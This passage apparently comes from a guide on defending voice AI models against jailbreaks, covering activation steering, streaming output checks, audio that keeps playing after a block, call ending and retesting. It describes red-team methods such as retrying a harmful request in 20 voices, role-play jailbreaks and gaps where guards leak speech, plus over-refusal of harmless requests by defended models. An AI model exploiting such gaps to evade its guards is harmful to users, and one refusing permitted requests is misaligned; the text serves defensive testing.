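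AEGIS leaves the original model unchanged and trains two small additions to it. The first reads an activation in a middle layer and gives the request a risk score g between 0 and 1. The second adjusts the later layers, where refusals arise:

new activation = old activation + α × g × learned adjustment

The system adjusts only requests with a risk score above a threshold, and it increases α, the strength of the adjustment, until the model appears ready to refuse. The risk score limits over-refusal the most. When Liao and colleagues removed it and adjusted every request, refusals of harmless questions rose by 21.9 points instead of 5.3.

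Across six models, AEGIS reduced the average unsafe rate from 17.9% to 0.4% when its training included examples from the same collection of jailbreaks as the test. When training excluded that collection, the average was 2.6%, though some models did much worse. On the JALMBench recordings, Voxtral Small's unsafe rate was 22.8% without AEGIS, 0.6% after training on similar recordings, and 13.2% after training on the other two collections.

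The effect on harmless questions also depends on how often the model refused them originally. Voxtral Small refused 3.2% of them, so an increase of 9.6 points quadrupled its rate. AEGIS needs access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a closed model can't install it. Liao and colleagues didn't test attacks aimed at AEGIS itself, and they report no figures for delay.

### Checks on speech as the model produces it

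Developers can also check the model's answer. OpenAI ran a moderation classifier on transcripts of GPT-4o's conversations and blocked output in certain high-severity categories. It also blocked output when the user's transcript contained erotic or violent language, because it thought such content could be more evocative or harmful when spoken. These checks can't detect a threatening tone or a scream.

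A separate classifier monitored GPT-4o's spoken answers and blocked any that departed from the preset voice. This was necessary because the model had occasionally imitated the user's voice by accident during testing. OpenAI reports that the classifier caught every meaningful departure in its tests (a recall of 1.0). Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages.

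The proportion of false alarms would probably be higher in everyday use. Suppose the model imitates a user in one conversation in 10,000, and the classifier wrongly stops one normal conversation in 1,000. Even if the classifier catches every imitation, about 10 of every 11 alarms would be false, because normal conversations are far more common. OpenAI acknowledged that moderation in languages other than English could disconnect more conversations than necessary.

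Developers who build on OpenAI's models can add their own checks to the classifiers OpenAI already runs on its Realtime API. By default, the toolkit described in OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* runs a developer's check after every 100 characters of the answer's transcript, and again at the end. The check can often stop unsafe words before the user hears them, because the model produces text faster than anyone could speak it.

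A hundred characters of English take roughly seven seconds to say. Suppose the model generates that much text in one second and the check takes another half-second. If the app then stops the sound at once, the user hears a second and a half of the passage. That prevents harm if the dangerous detail comes near the end, but not if it is in the first few words. A developer can instead wait to check until the answer is complete, which gives the check the full context, but the user may have heard much of the answer by then.

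Checking a spoken request before the model answers is harder than checking a typed one. The transcript of the user's speech can arrive after the model has begun to answer, and OpenAI describes it as only a rough guide. The model may also have interpreted the sound differently from the transcriber. As of February 2026, the Python version of OpenAI's toolkit supported only checks on the model's output. Developers can hold back each reply until they have checked the request, but this makes every user wait longer, including the great majority who ask for nothing harmful.

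Research on text models has found similar trade-offs. *FreoStream* (2026) notes that a filter checking a partial answer lacks the full context, so it blocks some harmless answers about sensitive subjects and misses some jailbreaks. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking one sentence at a time as a compromise between speed and context. A long sentence might take ten seconds to say aloud, so the user could hear much of it if playback didn't wait for the check.

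### Why speech is harder to withdraw

A chat app can hold a written answer until a filter approves it, or show the answer and later replace it with a warning. In the second case, the user may have read some of the answer but can no longer copy the instructions from the screen. A voice app can't take back words the user has heard, and it can't hold an answer for long without disrupting the conversation.

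Audio can keep playing after a safety check stops the model. According to OpenAI's API reference, the server produces audio faster than real time, so several seconds may be waiting in the user's app when an answer fails the check. Some types of connection clear this audio automatically, while others leave it to the developer. Pydantic, which makes tools for building voice agents, warns in its documentation that its command for interrupting the model never clears the audio waiting in the local speaker. If the developer forgets to clear it, users could still hear dangerous answers even if the filter detects every one.

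OpenAI's toolkit doesn't keep the final transcript of an interrupted answer, so testers who rely on the transcript can't tell how much the user heard. They should record the audio that the phone or app plays.

### Ending the call and acting against accounts

A user can try again after a single answer is stopped, so OpenAI can end a GPT-Live conversation in higher-risk cases. Its monitors for biological and chemical risks can also degrade the service for users who repeatedly abuse it. Action against an account can prevent new conversations as well.

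Guards that judge each recording separately may treat 20 versions of one harmful request as unrelated, but a system that keeps a history can detect the repetition. In tests by Feng and colleagues, trying 20 versions of a request in different voices took about 75 seconds, mostly to make the recordings and get the model's answers. That would be enough time for an automatic system to intervene, though the team didn't test one.

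Taking action against an abusive user's account depends on knowing who is speaking. An anonymous caller can ring again from another number, and several people may share one smart speaker. On a company's phone line, OpenAI's customer is the company, so the company has to find its own way to recognise repeat callers.

Ending a call by mistake may do more harm than refusing a request by mistake, especially if the caller is in distress. Instead of hanging up, GPT-Live can give a spoken safety message or written support resources. OpenAI hasn't published how often GPT-Live ends calls or how many it ends by mistake. A buyer should ask for both figures, broken down by language.

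### Retesting after adding a defence

After adding a defence, a developer should repeat the full matched test, using the same harmful and harmless requests in writing and in speech. A guard that checks only audio doesn't protect the text box in the same app, and a defensive prompt may make the model refuse harmless requests in both forms. Testing only harmful speech could miss both problems.

An invented example shows how a smaller safety gap can mislead.

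| | Unsafe, written (%) | Unsafe, spoken (%) | Harmless requests refused, written (%) | Harmless requests refused, spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| After | 1 | 1 | 8 | 35 |

The gap in unsafe answers between speech and text has fallen from five points to zero, but the model now refuses about a third of harmless spoken requests. The product would be much worse for people who rely on speech because they can't see a screen or type. The developer should compare each request's result before and after the change, for instance with the exact McNemar test, and look at the harmless requests that the model has started refusing. The harmless set should include ordinary requests from real customers as well as questions that only sound dangerous.

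The retest also needs attacks that the developer didn't use to build or adjust the defence. Voxtral Small's results with AEGIS show how much this can matter. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) makes the same case for text models. It used six open models to test six defences that check or alter the input, and notes that most such defences target attacks with a recognisable pattern, which a jailbreak that relies on meaning, such as a role-play, may lack. A developer who tuned a voice model's guard on read-aloud jailbreaks should therefore test it on role-play, new voices and other languages, and allow the same number of attempts with and without the guard.

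Some testers should know how the defences work, because real attackers may find out. Others should test the complete product without that knowledge, through the app or phone line that customers use. The developer should test each defence separately before testing them all together, to find out which ones cause false refusals.

For each spoken test, testers should log refusals and filter blocks, and also whether the system ended the call, how long the user waited for the first sound, and how many seconds of any unsafe answer the user heard. Two systems can both record an answer as "blocked" even if one played nothing and the other had already played the dangerous part.
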